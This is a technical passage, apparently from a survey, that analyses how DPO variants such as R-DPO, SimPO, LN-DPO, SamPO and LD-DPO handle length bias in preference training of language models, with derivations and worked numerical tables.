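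The two readings also allow different length terms. A penalty must depend only on a single answer, because the model writes and is penalized for one answer at a time, whereas a bias can also depend on the answer it is compared with. Ferrara and colleagues, for instance, count an answer as long if it has at least 1.5 times as many words as its partner, so the same answer can be long in one pair and not in another. R-DPO's term fits both readings because a difference in token counts is also a difference between two per-answer penalties.

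### How much length preference remains

Park and colleagues give the loss but do not calculate how much length preference a given α leaves in the model. The calculation below, which is not in their paper, assumes that the labels' preference for length is linear in the number of tokens and that training fits the labels perfectly.

Let the labels favor length by s log-odds per token, and let c(x, y) stand for everything else that affects them. The log-odds that the winner wins are then c(x, y_w) − c(x, y_l) + sΔ. A perfectly fitted R-DPO logit has the same value:

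u + αΔ = c(x, y_w) − c(x, y_l) + sΔ.

Subtracting αΔ from both sides gives u = c(x, y_w) − c(x, y_l) + (s − α)Δ. Now take two answers that are equal in c, one of them Δ tokens longer than the other. The c terms cancel. Since u is β times a difference of log-ratios, dividing by β gives

log [ π(longer) / π(shorter) ] − log [ π_ref(longer) / π_ref(shorter) ] = (s − α)Δ / β.

The trained model is therefore tilted toward length by (s − α)/β per token relative to the reference model. Ferrara and colleagues prove a similar result for an attribute that an answer either has or lacks. Moving an amount c from the annotators' bias into the reward changes the model's log-odds for that attribute by c/β.

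If β = 0.1 and s = 0.02, for example, an answer that is 50 tokens longer than an otherwise equal one is labeled the winner with log-odds of 1, or about 73% of the time.

| α | Tilt per token | Relative odds of an answer 50 tokens longer, compared with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain DPO) | +0.2 | about 22,000 times higher |
| 0.01 | +0.1 | about 148 times higher |
| 0.02 | 0 | unchanged |
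| 0.05 | −0.3 | about 3.3 million times lower |

The length term undercorrects when α is below s. When α is above s, the model learns to prefer shorter answers than the labels or the reference model would imply. At α = s, the model keeps the reference model's length preference, so it will still be wordy if the reference model is.

Zero tilt is also sometimes the wrong goal. The part of s that reflects annotators' preference for useful extra content should stay in the model, so on the bias reading α should match only the rest. As a numerical example of the independence problem from the product of experts, suppose 0.015 of the 0.02 came from useful content. The correct α would then be 0.005, and the model should end up with a tilt of 0.15 per token.

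The value of α that removes the tilt doesn't depend on β, but α must be more accurate when β is smaller, because a smaller β lets the model move further from its reference. If α is off by 0.001, the relative log-odds of two answers that differ by 100 tokens are off by 0.2 at β = 0.5, by 1 at β = 0.1 and by 2 at β = 0.05.

### The doubling in length, revisited

Division by β may also largely explain why a small length gap in Park and colleagues' data led to answers twice as long. A rough estimate of this effect needs only the average gap and β.

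When two answers to the same prompt differ in length by D tokens and s is small, the longer one wins with probability about 1/2 + sD/4, so the winner is longer than the loser by sD²/2 tokens on average. The average of D² is twice the variance of answer lengths for that prompt, so the expected gap is s times the variance. If the pairs resemble what the reference model writes, a small tilt of s/β per token lengthens the trained model's average answer by s/β times the same variance. The expected lengthening is therefore the gap in the data divided by β.

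With β = 0.1, the gap of 2.7 tokens in the summaries becomes an increase of 27 tokens over an average of about 37, and the gap of 3.9 tokens in the dialogues becomes an increase of 39 over about 78. These are increases of about 50 to 75%. The approximation works best for small changes, so here it gives only the order of magnitude. It does agree with Park and colleagues' finding that plain DPO produces longer answers at smaller β.

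The estimate also suggests that DPO's training method may not be the main cause of the amplification. Ordinary RLHF with the same β has the same ideal model, so it should amplify a length preference in the labels by the same factor.

### Where the assumptions fail

A linear length term fits poorly when judges' preference for length levels off. Suppose the labels favor the longer answer by 0.5 when it has 50 extra tokens and by 0.7 when it has 200. With α = 0.005, the length expert supplies 0.25 and 1.0, which leaves +0.25 and −0.3 for the language model to fit. This α undercorrects when the answers are similar in length and overcorrects when their lengths are very different, and no single value would fix both.

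Real training also stops before it fits the labels perfectly. Ferrara and colleagues measured how far short it falls in an experiment on names instead of length. They started with the small DPO model that had learned to sign almost every answer with a favored kind of first name. They turned its answers into pairs that differed only in the name, and included each pair in both orders so that the labels favored neither kind of name. They added a fixed offset b to the logit. A perfect fit has u = −b, so the offset should push the model's log-odds away from the favored names by b/β.

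| Intended shift in log-odds | Shift after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| 3.39 | 2.24 |
| 4.42 | 3.13 |
| 5.13 | 3.79 |

The model moved two thirds to three quarters of the intended distance. The shortfall was a little over 1 each time, and Ferrara and colleagues attribute it to the number of training steps. They then chose a larger offset to compensate, which brought the rate of favored names to about one half. The formula thus seems to give the right direction and roughly the right size, but a coefficient that would be exact after unlimited training is somewhat too weak in practice.

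A perfect fit would have to cover every answer the model could write, but the dataset contains only a few. On the dataset's answers, Park and colleagues found little or no correlation between length and implicit reward, and a negative one when α was large, as (s − α)/β predicts. On answers the trained models wrote, longer answers had higher implicit rewards at every α tested, and length explained 30 to 46% of the variation in reward. The formula therefore predicts how the model ranks answers like those in the training data better than it predicts how long the model's own answers will be.

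### Two methods that reuse the term

*Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* applies the loss in several rounds. Each round builds a new synthetic preference dataset and minimizes

−log σ( β·pm + α·lm ),

where pm, the preference margin, is the winner's log-ratio minus the loser's, and lm, the length margin, is |y_w| − |y_l|. Since β·pm is the u of plain DPO, this is R-DPO's loss in other symbols. The difference lies in the reference model. Each round starts from the latest version of the model and also uses a frozen copy of that version as its reference.

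Each round adds its tilt to the previous round's model, so if s and α stay the same, the tilt after k rounds is k(s − α)/β per token relative to the original model. At β = 0.1, an α that is too low by 0.001 raises the log-odds of an answer with 100 extra tokens by 1 after one round and by 3 after three rounds, which multiplies its odds by about 20. If α is too high, a tilt toward short answers accumulates in the same way. In practice, s will change between rounds because the answers in the new pairs come from a different model, so an α that worked in one round may not suit the next.

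Chen and colleagues combine the length term with two other corrections in a method called DPO-COV, for corruption, overoptimization and verbosity. They write ω for the length coefficient. If ξ is the estimated error in a pair's label, counted in the labeled winner's favor, the loss for one pair is

−log σ( u + ωΔ + ξ ) + λ|ξ| − βη log π(y_w|x).

The ξ inside the sigmoid lets the method treat a surprising label as a mistake, and λ sets the penalty for doing so. The last term, with strength η, raises the winner's probability directly. It discourages the model from moving toward answers unlike those in the data, because the estimated reward of such answers may be far too high. With λ at 1 or more and η = 0, both additions disappear and the loss is R-DPO's.

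The error term can work against the length term. For λ below 1, Chen and colleagues show that the best ξ is log(1/λ − 1) − u − ωΔ when that is positive, and zero otherwise. Substituting this into the loss caps the pair's gradient weight at λ. Pairs whose label contradicts the combined prediction are most likely to reach the cap, and when ω is large, these include pairs with short winners. In the earlier table, a winner 50 tokens shorter had a weight of 0.92 at a coefficient of 0.05. With λ = 0.7, which Chen and colleagues use, DPO-COV would reduce that weight to 0.70 and treat the label as partly a mistake. Their ω is far smaller, so a difference of 50 tokens hardly changes the logit and the conflict rarely arises.

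DPO-COV also has an online version, which collects new pairs during training. One answer in each pair comes from the current model and one from the reference model, and a judge such as GPT-4 chooses between them. The length term stays the same, but the last term changes sign and applies to the reference model's answer, to encourage unfamiliar answers.

Chen and colleagues prove that, under assumptions about the reward and the coverage of the data, the gap between the offline method's model and the best possible model shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of pairs. They measure this gap by the true reward minus ω per token, minus the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. More data therefore brings the model closer to the best trade-off for the chosen ω, whether or not that ω was a sensible choice.

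## Length-normalized margins in SimPO and similar objectives

R-DPO adds a length term to the logit. Other methods divide an answer's score by its length, which makes the score an average over tokens. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) introduced the best known of these methods, simple preference optimization (SimPO). Dividing by length also adds a length term with the same sign as R-DPO's, but its coefficient varies from pair to pair and changes as the model trains, instead of being set by hand.

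### The SimPO loss

Let a be the average log-probability of an answer's tokens, a = log π(y|x) / |y|. An average of −1.0 means that the model gave the tokens a typical probability (a geometric mean) of about 37%. For one pair,

SimPO loss = −log σ( βa_w − βa_l − γ ).

SimPO has no reference model, and its target margin γ is the same for every pair. Meng and colleagues used β from 2.0 to 2.5 and γ from 0.3 to 1.6 in their four main setups. These β values are larger than DPO's 0.1 because SimPO's β multiplies an average over tokens, which is much smaller in magnitude than a sum.

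Meng and colleagues' first reason for averaging is a mismatch between training and generation in DPO. DPO's implicit reward depends on a reference model that isn't used during generation, so the answer with the higher implicit reward in a pair can still be the less probable one. Among the UltraFeedback training pairs that DPO ranked correctly by implicit reward, the preferred answer had the lower average log-probability almost half the time. Meng and colleagues chose the average because it is commonly used to rank candidates in beam search, which keeps several partial answers at once while generating text, and to pick answers to multiple-choice questions.

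This argument is weaker for chat models, which usually sample one token at a time, as Meng and colleagues' models did on AlpacaEval. Sampling doesn't rank finished answers by any score. If anything, the sum matters more than the average for sampling, because the sum is the log of the probability that the model will write that answer.

The other reason to divide by length is that every token has a negative log-probability, so the sum usually gets lower as an answer gets longer. Meng and colleagues argue that a model trained on plain sums has to inflate the probabilities of long winners to rank them first, which risks degenerate text. When they removed the division, the model produced long, repetitive answers.

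Dropping the reference model also cuts running time by about 20% and memory use by 10% in their tests. But DPO doesn't need to keep its reference model in memory either. *Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute for AI's report on an openly documented training recipe, describes computing the reference model's log-probabilities once and storing them.

### The length term inside an average

The decomposition below is not in Meng and colleagues' paper. Let L be an answer's length in tokens, so that La is its summed log-probability, and let L̄ and ā be the means of L and a over the two answers in a pair. Then

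L_w·a_w − L_l·a_l = L̄(a_w − a_l) + ā(L_w − L_l).

This is exact, because the cross terms cancel when we multiply out the right side. Writing Δ for L_w − L_l as before, we can solve for a_w − a_l and multiply by β. Since ā is negative, −ā = |ā|, and the result is

β(a_w − a_l) = (β/L̄)(L_w·a_w − L_l·a_l) + (β|ā|/L̄)Δ.

The left side is SimPO's logit before γ is subtracted. The first term on the right is the difference between the summed log-probabilities, scaled by β/L̄ instead of β. The second is a length term that, like R-DPO's, raises the logit when the winner is longer. Its effective coefficient is β|ā|/L̄ instead of R-DPO's α.

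Suppose a winner has 200 tokens with an average log-probability of −1.0, and a loser has 100 tokens with an average of −1.2. The winner's tokens are more probable on average, but its summed log-probability is −200 and the loser's is −120, a difference of −80. With β = 2.5, L̄ = 150 and ā = −1.1, the effective coefficient is 2.5 × 1.1 / 150, or about 0.018 per token. The rescaled sum contributes −1.33 to the logit and the length term contributes +1.83. They sum to 0.5, which equals 2.5 × (−1.0 + 1.2).

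For each extra token in the winner, the length term adds |ā|, the size of the average per-token log-probability in that pair. Here, 100 extra tokens add 110, which turns the deficit of 80 into a lead of 30.

### Why a plain sum leads to long answers

Training on plain sums produces long answers, because a sum penalizes long winners and the model has to offset that penalty to fit the labels. R-DPO's length term has a plus sign for the same reason.

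The gradient weights show how this happens. Multiplying the sums by 1/60, which is β/L̄ in the example, puts the two losses on a similar scale. The table adds a second pair with the same averages but the lengths swapped, so the winner has 100 tokens and the loser has 200.

| Pair | Logit from sums | Weight from sums | Logit from averages | Weight from averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner 200 tokens, loser 100 | −1.33 | 0.79 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
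| Winner 100 tokens, loser 200 | +2.33 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.38 |

With sums, the pair with the long winner has about nine times the weight of the other pair, so the model learns mostly from long winners. Using averages gives the two pairs equal weight.

The long winner's average log-probability per token must rise from −1.0 to −0.6 for the first pair's logit to reach even zero, if the loser's average stays the same. This raises the typical token probability from 37% to 55%. Repetitive text is very predictable, which may be why Meng and colleagues saw so much repetition without dividing by length.

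There is also a theoretical reason to expect long answers. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) derive the core of SimPO from an objective that replaces the penalty for leaving a reference model with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability. The ideal model then gives each answer a probability proportional to e^(r/β), and repeating DPO's steps gives a difference of summed log-probabilities. Under this ideal model, answers with equal reward are equally probable, whatever their length. But each additional token multiplies the number of possible answers by the size of the vocabulary, so if rewards stay within bounds, nearly all the probability goes to answers near the maximum length. In DPO, the reference model prevents this by giving each long answer a tiny probability.

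Çağatan and Akgün stress that the division by length and the margin γ are practical additions that do not follow from their derivation. R-DPO's length term, by contrast, follows from a stated penalty on length.

Contrastive preference optimization (CPO), another method without a reference model, sums token log-probabilities without dividing by length and adds a term that raises the preferred answer's probability. In Meng and colleagues' tests, models trained with CPO wrote answers about 50% longer than those trained with SimPO.

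### How far the expert reading holds

The identity for adding logits implies that σ(βa_w − βa_l) is at every moment the product of two experts. One has the rescaled sum as its logit, and the other has the length term, but this length expert is not fixed.

The coefficient of SimPO's length term differs between pairs because it contains L̄. The term can also be written as β|ā| times Δ/L̄, so it scales with the length difference relative to the pair's average length. At ā = −1.1 and β = 2.5, a winner of 200 tokens against a loser of 100 gets a credit of 1.83, and so does a winner of 1,000 tokens against a loser of 500. R-DPO with α = 0.018 would give them 1.8 and 9. The ratio Δ/L̄ is always below 2, so SimPO's credit stays below 5.5 at these values of ā and β. If judges' preference for length levels off, this shape may fit it better than R-DPO's straight line, though nobody has fitted it to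 any judge.

The coefficient depends on average log-probability as well as length. Unusual wording lowers that average, which increases the credit per token. The credit also changes during training. If ā rises from −1.1 to −0.8 in the example, the coefficient falls from 0.018 to 0.013.

Most importantly, SimPO's length term contains the trained model's own probabilities, so it has a gradient. R-DPO's term only scales the whole update from a pair, while SimPO's also changes the balance between the two answers. In the example, SimPO multiplies the gradient of the winner's summed log-probability by 2.5/200 = 0.0125 and that of the loser's by 2.5/100 = 0.025, before applying the pair's weight. Each token in the long winner gets half the weight of each token in the short loser. Meng and colleagues see this as a main difference from DPO, in which longer answers get larger updates because they have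 more tokens.

We can't discard the length term after training because it doesn't exist separately from the model. If every token in both answers becomes less probable by the same factor, the length term grows and the rescaled sum falls by the same amount, so the loss doesn't change. The decomposition is a way to compare SimPO with R-DPO, and "length expert" is only an analogy for the effect of dividing by length.

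### What the target margin does

The margin γ is a constant, so it does not correct for length. In the example, γ = 1.4 lowers the logit from 0.5 to −0.9 and raises the pair's weight from 0.38 to 0.71. It would have the same effect if the lengths of the two responses were swapped.

Meng and colleagues note that statisticians call a constant like SimPO's margin a home advantage. A Bradley-Terry model of a sports league can give the home team a fixed bonus in every match. SimPO always gives this bonus to the dispreferred response.

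This also means γ isn't an expert. An expert predicts which of two answers won, so its logit must change sign when we swap the answers, as R-DPO's αΔ does. SimPO subtracts γ from the labeled winner's side, whichever answer that is, so applying it requires knowing the label.

γ can strengthen a length preference rather than correct it, because the margin exaggerates any preference that the labels contain. In the earlier example of 100 pairs in which the longer answer wins 80, the updates cancel at a logit of about 1.4 without a margin. With γ = 1.4, they cancel only when β times the difference in averages reaches about 2.5.

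### Length-normalized DPO

The same division works with a reference model. Length-normalized DPO (LN-DPO) replaces each log-probability with a log-ratio. If m is an answer's average log-ratio,

m = (1/|y|) log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ],

the loss for one pair is −log σ( βm_w − βm_l ).

Accounts of the origin of length-normalized DPO differ. *Tulu 3* traces it to the original DPO paper but says that nobody had found good settings until Meng and colleagues' work. Meng and colleagues present it as a response to researchers who asked whether SimPO's ideas could help DPO. Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, introduce the name LN-DPO and report that it is less sensitive than DPO to the choice of settings.

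DPO needs division by length less than SimPO does, because its reference already offsets most of the log-probability a response loses by being longer. Meng and colleagues show this by rewriting DPO as a loss on the model's own summed log-probabilities, minus a margin for each pair that equals β times the difference between the reference's sums. If the reference has the averages from the earlier example and β = 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (−80) = −8, and subtracting it adds 8 to the logit. The identity splits this 8 into +11 for the winner's extra length and −3 for its better tokens. Plain DPO therefore already adds 0.11 for each extra token, and this amount stays fixed because the reference is frozen.

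LN-DPO therefore only has to deal with what has changed since training began. The identity holds for m as well as for a:

β(m_w − m_l) = (β/L̄)(L_w·m_w − L_l·m_l) − (βm̄/L̄)Δ,

where m̄ is the mean of the two average log-ratios. The effective coefficient is now −βm̄/L̄. At the start of training every log-ratio is zero, so the coefficient is zero too. It becomes positive, like R-DPO's, if the tokens in the pair become less probable on average, and negative if they become more probable. In SimPO, by contrast, the coefficient is positive from the start and never changes sign.

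The table shows both versions of the identity for a 200-token winner and a 100-token loser, with β = 2.5 for SimPO and β = 5 for LN-DPO.

| Case | Winner's average | Loser's average | Difference in sums | Rescaled sum | Length term | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO (before γ) | −1.00 | −1.20 | −80 | −1.33 | +1.83 | 0.50 |
| LN-DPO at the start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LN-DPO, tokens less probable | −0.05 | −0.15 | +5 | +0.17 | +0.33 | 0.50 |
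| LN-DPO, tokens more probable | +0.15 | +0.05 | +25 | +0.83 | −0.33 | 0.50 |

The last two rows have the same LN-DPO loss but describe very different models. Relative to the reference, the odds of the long winner over the short loser have risen by a factor of e^5, or about 150, in one case and e^25, or about 72 billion, in the other. The losses match because shifting every token's log-ratio by the same amount doesn't change LN-DPO's loss, though it does change plain DPO's, since its logit contains the difference in sums.

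Averaging log-probabilities over tokens, as in *Limite 1B*, removes the effect of length from the reward, which is the usual reason for doing it. But a model generates answers with probabilities that depend on the sum, and the sum can still favor long answers.

Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) note in *RainbowPO* that maximizing an average log-ratio is equivalent to maximizing the summed log-ratio minus a multiple of length, where the multiple may depend on the prompt. In the pairwise identity that multiple is m̄, so it can be negative.

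We can also ask how much of the labels' length preference remains. For R-DPO, a perfect fit leaves a tilt of (s − α)/β per token toward longer answers, where s is the labels' preference per token. Putting in LN-DPO's effective values gives

tilt per token = sL̄/β + m̄.

With s = 0.02, L̄ = 150 and β = 5, this is 0.6 + m̄, compared with 0.2 for plain DPO at β = 0.1. To remove the tilt, m̄ would have to fall to −0.6, making the typical token about 45% less probable than under the reference. So if the labels favor longer answers, dividing by length does not by itself cancel that preference.

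In practice, Zhao et al. and Ahrabian et al. both found that LN-DPO shortened answers. One possible reason is that m̄ is often negative, since DPO training can lower the probabilities of both answers. Another is that training stops well before a perfect fit, and until then dividing by length keeps long answers from dominating the updates. Neither group measured how much each reason contributes.

When both answers have the same length L, the length term vanishes and LN-DPO is DPO with β/L in place of β. Meng and colleagues found that normalization helped DPO on a dataset with a strong length bias but not on one where winners and losers had similar lengths. The second dataset has little length difference for the division to correct, though dividing still changes the effective β.

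SimPO can be seen as LN-DPO with an imaginary reference. Zhao and colleagues suggest this reading because adding γ to DPO made their results steadily worse, which would be odd if a margin were useful in itself. LN-DPO's loss becomes SimPO's if the reference ranks every training pair correctly and by the same amount, with an average log-probability γ/β higher for the winner than for the loser. With γ = 1.4 and β = 2.5, the gap is 0.56 per token.

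They then combined the imaginary reference with the real one. If t is the weight on the real reference, the logit is

β(a_w − a_l) − tβ(a_ref,w − a_ref,l) − (1 − t)γ,

where a_ref is an answer's average log-probability under the reference. Setting t = 0 gives SimPO and t = 1 gives LN-DPO. An intermediate value gave the best results, so a real reference seems to contribute something that γ does not. It also changes the length term, whose effective coefficient at the start of training is (1 − t) times SimPO's.

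### RRHF and ORPO

Two earlier methods also compare averages without a reference model. RRHF, from 2023, uses the ranking loss max(0, a_l − a_w), plus a term that raises the winner's summed log-probability. The ranking loss is zero when the winner has the higher average, as in the SimPO example, where the winner's average is −1.0 and the loser's is −1.2. Since RRHF has no sigmoid, its ranking loss doesn't correspond to a probability that the winner wins, and the product-of-experts identity doesn't apply.

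ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization), from 2024, turns each average back into a typical token probability, p = e^a, and compares odds:

ORPO loss = −log p_w − λ log σ( log [ p_w/(1 − p_w) ] − log [ p_l/(1 − p_l) ] ).

The first term raises the winner's average log-probability, and λ sets the weight of the comparison. Zhao and colleagues show that when a_w is above a_l, the logit in the second term is at least (a_w − a_l)/(1 − p_l), and close to this bound when the gap is small. ORPO's comparison is thus roughly SimPO's with γ removed and β replaced by 1/(1 − p_l). In the running example p_l is about 0.30, so this factor is about 1.43 and the approximate logit is 0.29, compared with an exact value of 0.30. ORPO's length term has the same sign as SimPO's and, for this pair, an effective coefficient of about 0.010 per token.

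### Current use of length-normalized DPO

Several openly documented recipes for training language models now use LN-DPO. *Tulu 3* chose it after a comparison on UltraFeedback. The starting model had an average benchmark score of 55.7, which LN-DPO raised to 57.3 with its best settings. Plain DPO scored 55.2 and SimPO at most 52.9. But the comparison was uneven, because LN-DPO was tried with six sets of settings, SimPO with two and plain DPO with one. LN-DPO's scores ranged from 46.8 to 57.3 depending on the settings.

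The same institute kept the method for later models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) applies the Tülu 3 recipe with small changes, and *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) gives the released settings for the smallest OLMo 2 model. *Olmo 3* (2025) uses LN-DPO for its ordinary chat model and for its "Think" models, which write out their reasoning before answering. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) uses it in the first preference stage of a 70-billion-parameter model.

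| Recipe | Model | Preference pairs | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tulu 3* | 8B | 271,409 | 5 |
| *Tulu 3* | 70B | 334,302 | 5 |
| OLMo 2, from *What a Weight Update Buys* | 1B | 378,301 | 5 |
| *Olmo 3* | 7B Think | 150,000 | 5 |
| *Olmo 3* | 32B Think | 200,000 | 5 |
| *Olmo 3* | 7B Instruct | 260,000 | 5 |
| *Apertus 1.5* | 70B | 245,898 | 25 |

*Limite 1B* also uses β = 5. The value seems to have spread with the recipe, but its equivalent in plain DPO depends on the length of the answers. It corresponds to β = 0.1 when both answers are 50 tokens long, 0.01 at 500 tokens, and 0.001 for reasoning of 5,000 tokens. The same β therefore lets a model move much further from its reference on long answers than on short ones. Apertus's β of 25 corresponds to 0.1 at 250 tokens.

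After reinforcement learning, the 70B Apertus model's answers averaged 253 tokens, and its developers did not need them to be shorter. Training the model next with online DPO, which generates new answers during training, made its answers short and brittle. The developers added a stage of LN-DPO on a fixed dataset before the online stage, and after both stages answers averaged 495 tokens.

Outside these model families, *FuseChat-3.0* (2025) uses LN-DPO to train smaller models on answers from several larger ones. It reports an average score of 47.3 for a Llama 3.1 8B model, compared with 46.2 for plain DPO. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) uses LN-DPO to compare preference datasets across eight models, with β = 5 for most of them.

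It's easy to miss whether a recipe uses standard or length-normalized DPO. *When Data is the Algorithm* describes the DPO objective as inherently length-normalized, which isn't true of the original loss. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) correctly distinguishes standard DPO from the normalized variant used for OLMo. When a report gives only the name DPO, a β of 5 or more suggests the normalized loss, since standard DPO usually uses 0.1 or less.

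## Discounting the extra tokens of the longer answer

R-DPO adds a number to DPO's sum over tokens, and length normalization divides that sum. Two methods from 2024 instead discount the extra tokens of the longer answer. SamPO, by Lu and colleagues, compares equal numbers of tokens from the two answers. LD-DPO (length-desensitized DPO), by Liu and colleagues, gives less weight to the longer answer's tokens past the length of the shorter one. Both groups argue that DPO's loss itself favors length, in addition to any bias in the labels. Their methods usually shorten answers, but the argument has gaps.

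### SamPO

Let ℓ_t be the log-ratio of a single token, and let n be the number of tokens in the shorter answer. SamPO draws n tokens at random from each answer and ignores the rest:

logit = β Σ_{t in S_w} ℓ_t − β Σ_{t in S_l} ℓ_t,

where S_w and S_l are the two samples. The shorter answer keeps all its tokens. SamPO has no length coefficient to set. It equals plain DPO when both answers have the same length, and it ignores a larger share of the longer answer as the gap grows.

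The logit averages βn(m_w − m_l) over many draws, where m_w and m_l are again the average log-ratios. So on average SamPO is length-normalized DPO with βn in place of β. Lu and colleagues also tried using the averages directly, multiplied by the mean length of the two answers. They preferred sampling because averaging removes the variation among tokens.

On average, SamPO subtracts βm_longΔ from plain DPO's logit, where m_long is the longer answer's average log-ratio. This is the same as adding a length term with coefficient −βm_long. As in length-normalized DPO, the coefficient starts at zero and can change sign as training alters the token probabilities.

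### LD-DPO

LD-DPO keeps the first n tokens of the longer answer at full weight and multiplies the log-probability of each later token by a constant between 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues call this constant α, but it is unrelated to R-DPO's α, so we will write ρ:

log π̂(y|x) = Σ_{t≤n} log π(y_t | x, y_<t) + ρ Σ_{t>n} log π(y_t | x, y_<t).

Setting ρ = 1 gives plain DPO, and at ρ = 0 the trained model's probabilities after token n have no effect on the loss. Values in between are meant to remove a preference for length itself while keeping some of the information about quality from the extra text.

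Liu and colleagues define the discount for the trained model and give no matching formula for the reference. The difference matters. If the reference gets the same discount, each extra token contributes ρℓ_t instead of ℓ_t. If the reference keeps its full sum, the longer answer also gains

β(1 − ρ) · |log π_ref(extra tokens)|.

Like R-DPO's length term, this gain raises the logit when the winner is longer, and it applies from the first step. With β = 0.1, ρ = 0.5 and an average log-probability of −1.0, the gain is 0.05 per extra token, which happens to equal the α that Liu and colleagues used for R-DPO in their comparisons. Later tokens are often easier to predict, so the real gain may be smaller.

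### One pair by hand

Suppose the winner's five tokens have log-ratios 0.4, 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and the loser's three have 0.1, −0.2 and 0.4. SamPO draws three of the winner's five tokens, and their log-ratios sum to between 0.6 and 1.2, depending on the draw. LD-DPO keeps the first three, which sum to 0.8, and discounts the last two, which sum to 0.7. The last row assumes that the reference model gives each of those two tokens a log-probability of −1.0.

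| Method | Winner | Loser | Difference | Logit at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 1.50 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.120 |
| SamPO, average draw | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.060 |
| LD-DPO, ρ = 0.5, reference discounted | 1.15 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.085 |
| LD-DPO, ρ = 0, reference discounted | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| LD-DPO, ρ = 0.5, reference in full | 2.15 | 0.30 | 1.85 | 0.185 |

SamPO takes its tokens from anywhere in the longer answer, while LD-DPO discounts only the end. In *Earlier Tokens Contribute More*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) compared three chat models with their DPO-trained versions and found that DPO had changed the predictions most at early positions, which is a reason to prefer LD-DPO's approach. Their method multiplies the log-ratio at position t by γ^t, with γ slightly below 1, so it needs no cutoff. At γ = 0.98, 100 tokens have a total weight of 43 and 200 tokens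 have 49.

A fixed length expert predicts the winner from two token counts. SamPO's correction depends on the trained model's current probabilities, so it changes during training, and two pairs with identical lengths can get corrections of opposite sign. Even if we put the correction through a sigmoid to get a probability, it would only be part of the model's own prediction. The same is true of LD-DPO's discount on log-ratios. The extra gain from an undiscounted reference is a fixed expert, because it is frozen and changes sign when we swap the answers, but it depends on the answers' text as well as their lengths.

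### Can the loss favor length when the labels don't?

Suppose judges care only about content, and the longer answer wins half the time. Lu and colleagues' argument that DPO would still lengthen answers has four steps:

1. The implicit reward is a sum over tokens.
2. DPO therefore overestimates the reward gap when the winner is longer and underestimates it when the winner is shorter.
3. Pairs with overestimated gaps contribute more to the gradient.
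4. The model therefore learns mostly from long winners.

The first step is true by definition. The second fails at the start of training, when every log-ratio is zero and every pair has a logit of 0 and a weight of 0.5. To see what happens later, we can rearrange the identity for length-normalized DPO to give plain DPO's logit:

u = βL̄(m_w − m_l) + βm̄Δ.

Only the second term depends on which answer is longer, and it is zero unless the tokens of both answers have, on average, become more or less probable. The table shows both versions of a pair with lengths of 200 and 100 tokens, β = 0.1 and m_w − m_l = 0.04.

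| Average log-ratio m̄ | Logit, long winner | Weight | Logit, short winner | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −0.4 | 0.60 | 1.6 | 0.17 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| +0.1 | 1.6 | 0.17 | −0.4 | 0.60 |

The third step gets the direction wrong. The weight is σ(−logit), as in Lu and colleagues' own gradient formula, so an overestimated gap gives a pair *less* weight. They thank a reader for correcting that formula in an earlier draft, and the claim in the text may predate the correction.

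The conclusion could still be right for a different reason. DPO often lowers the probabilities of both answers, which makes m̄ negative, and in the first row, long winners then get more than three times the weight of short ones. But this weighting can only affect the path of training. With unbiased labels, s is zero, so a model that fits them perfectly has no tilt toward length, because the tilt is s/β.

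A long answer also has more tokens to update. This doesn't favor length by itself, since training raises the probability of those tokens when the long answer wins and lowers it when the short one does. With balanced labels, the two happen equally often.

Liu and colleagues argue from the slopes of the loss, building on a result by Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024) in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*. For a 200-token winner and a 100-token loser, both with an average log-probability of −1.0, the loss is e^100 times steeper with respect to the winner's probability than the loser's. Because Liu and colleagues' argument uses probabilities instead of log-ratios, it applies from the first training step, unlike Lu and colleagues' argument.

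However, the imbalance disappears when measured in log-probability. Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this in *AdaDPO*, although their method also builds on the ratio of slopes. In *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) likewise derive equal and opposite updates to the raw scores of the winner and the loser. But they assume that every answer's score is about equally sensitive to the parameters, which leaves out any effect of length on that sensitivity.

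Liu and colleagues also have to assume that making a loser less probable may not affect answer length. Long winners would then lengthen the model's answers, and long losers would not shorten them. Their experiment on Llama 3 8B Instruct counts against this. Discounting only winners shortened AlpacaEval answers by 41 tokens, discounting only losers shortened them by 42, and discounting both shortened them by 85. If losers had no effect on length, the reduction from discounting only losers should have been near zero.

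Neither group trained on labels known to be free of length bias. Lu and colleagues came closest by training on two subsets of UltraFeedback, each with 27,000 pairs. On the subset where the preferred answer was shorter, plain DPO averaged 40.6 across five benchmarks and SamPO averaged 49.7. On the subset where it was longer, DPO averaged 51.0 and SamPO 50.8. Summing over tokens seems to make DPO fragile when the preferred answers are shorter, but its low score may also come from learning the length pattern in those labels too strongly.

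### The 2024 results

Lu and colleagues tested SamPO on three models. The score in the first two rows is the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2. The score in the other two is the ordinary win rate against the starting model, judged by GPT-4.

| Model and training data | Tokens, start | Tokens, DPO | Tokens, SamPO | Score, DPO | Score, SamPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 13B, UltraFeedback | 262 | 372 | 339 | 15.0% | 17.6% |
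| Llama 3 8B Instruct, UltraFeedback | 421 | 422 | 375 | 23.2% | 32.0% |
| Pythia 2.8B, Anthropic dialogues | – | 250 | 113 | 74.5% | 82.8% |
| Pythia 2.8B, Reddit summaries | – | 54 | 70 | 61.0% | 65.7% |

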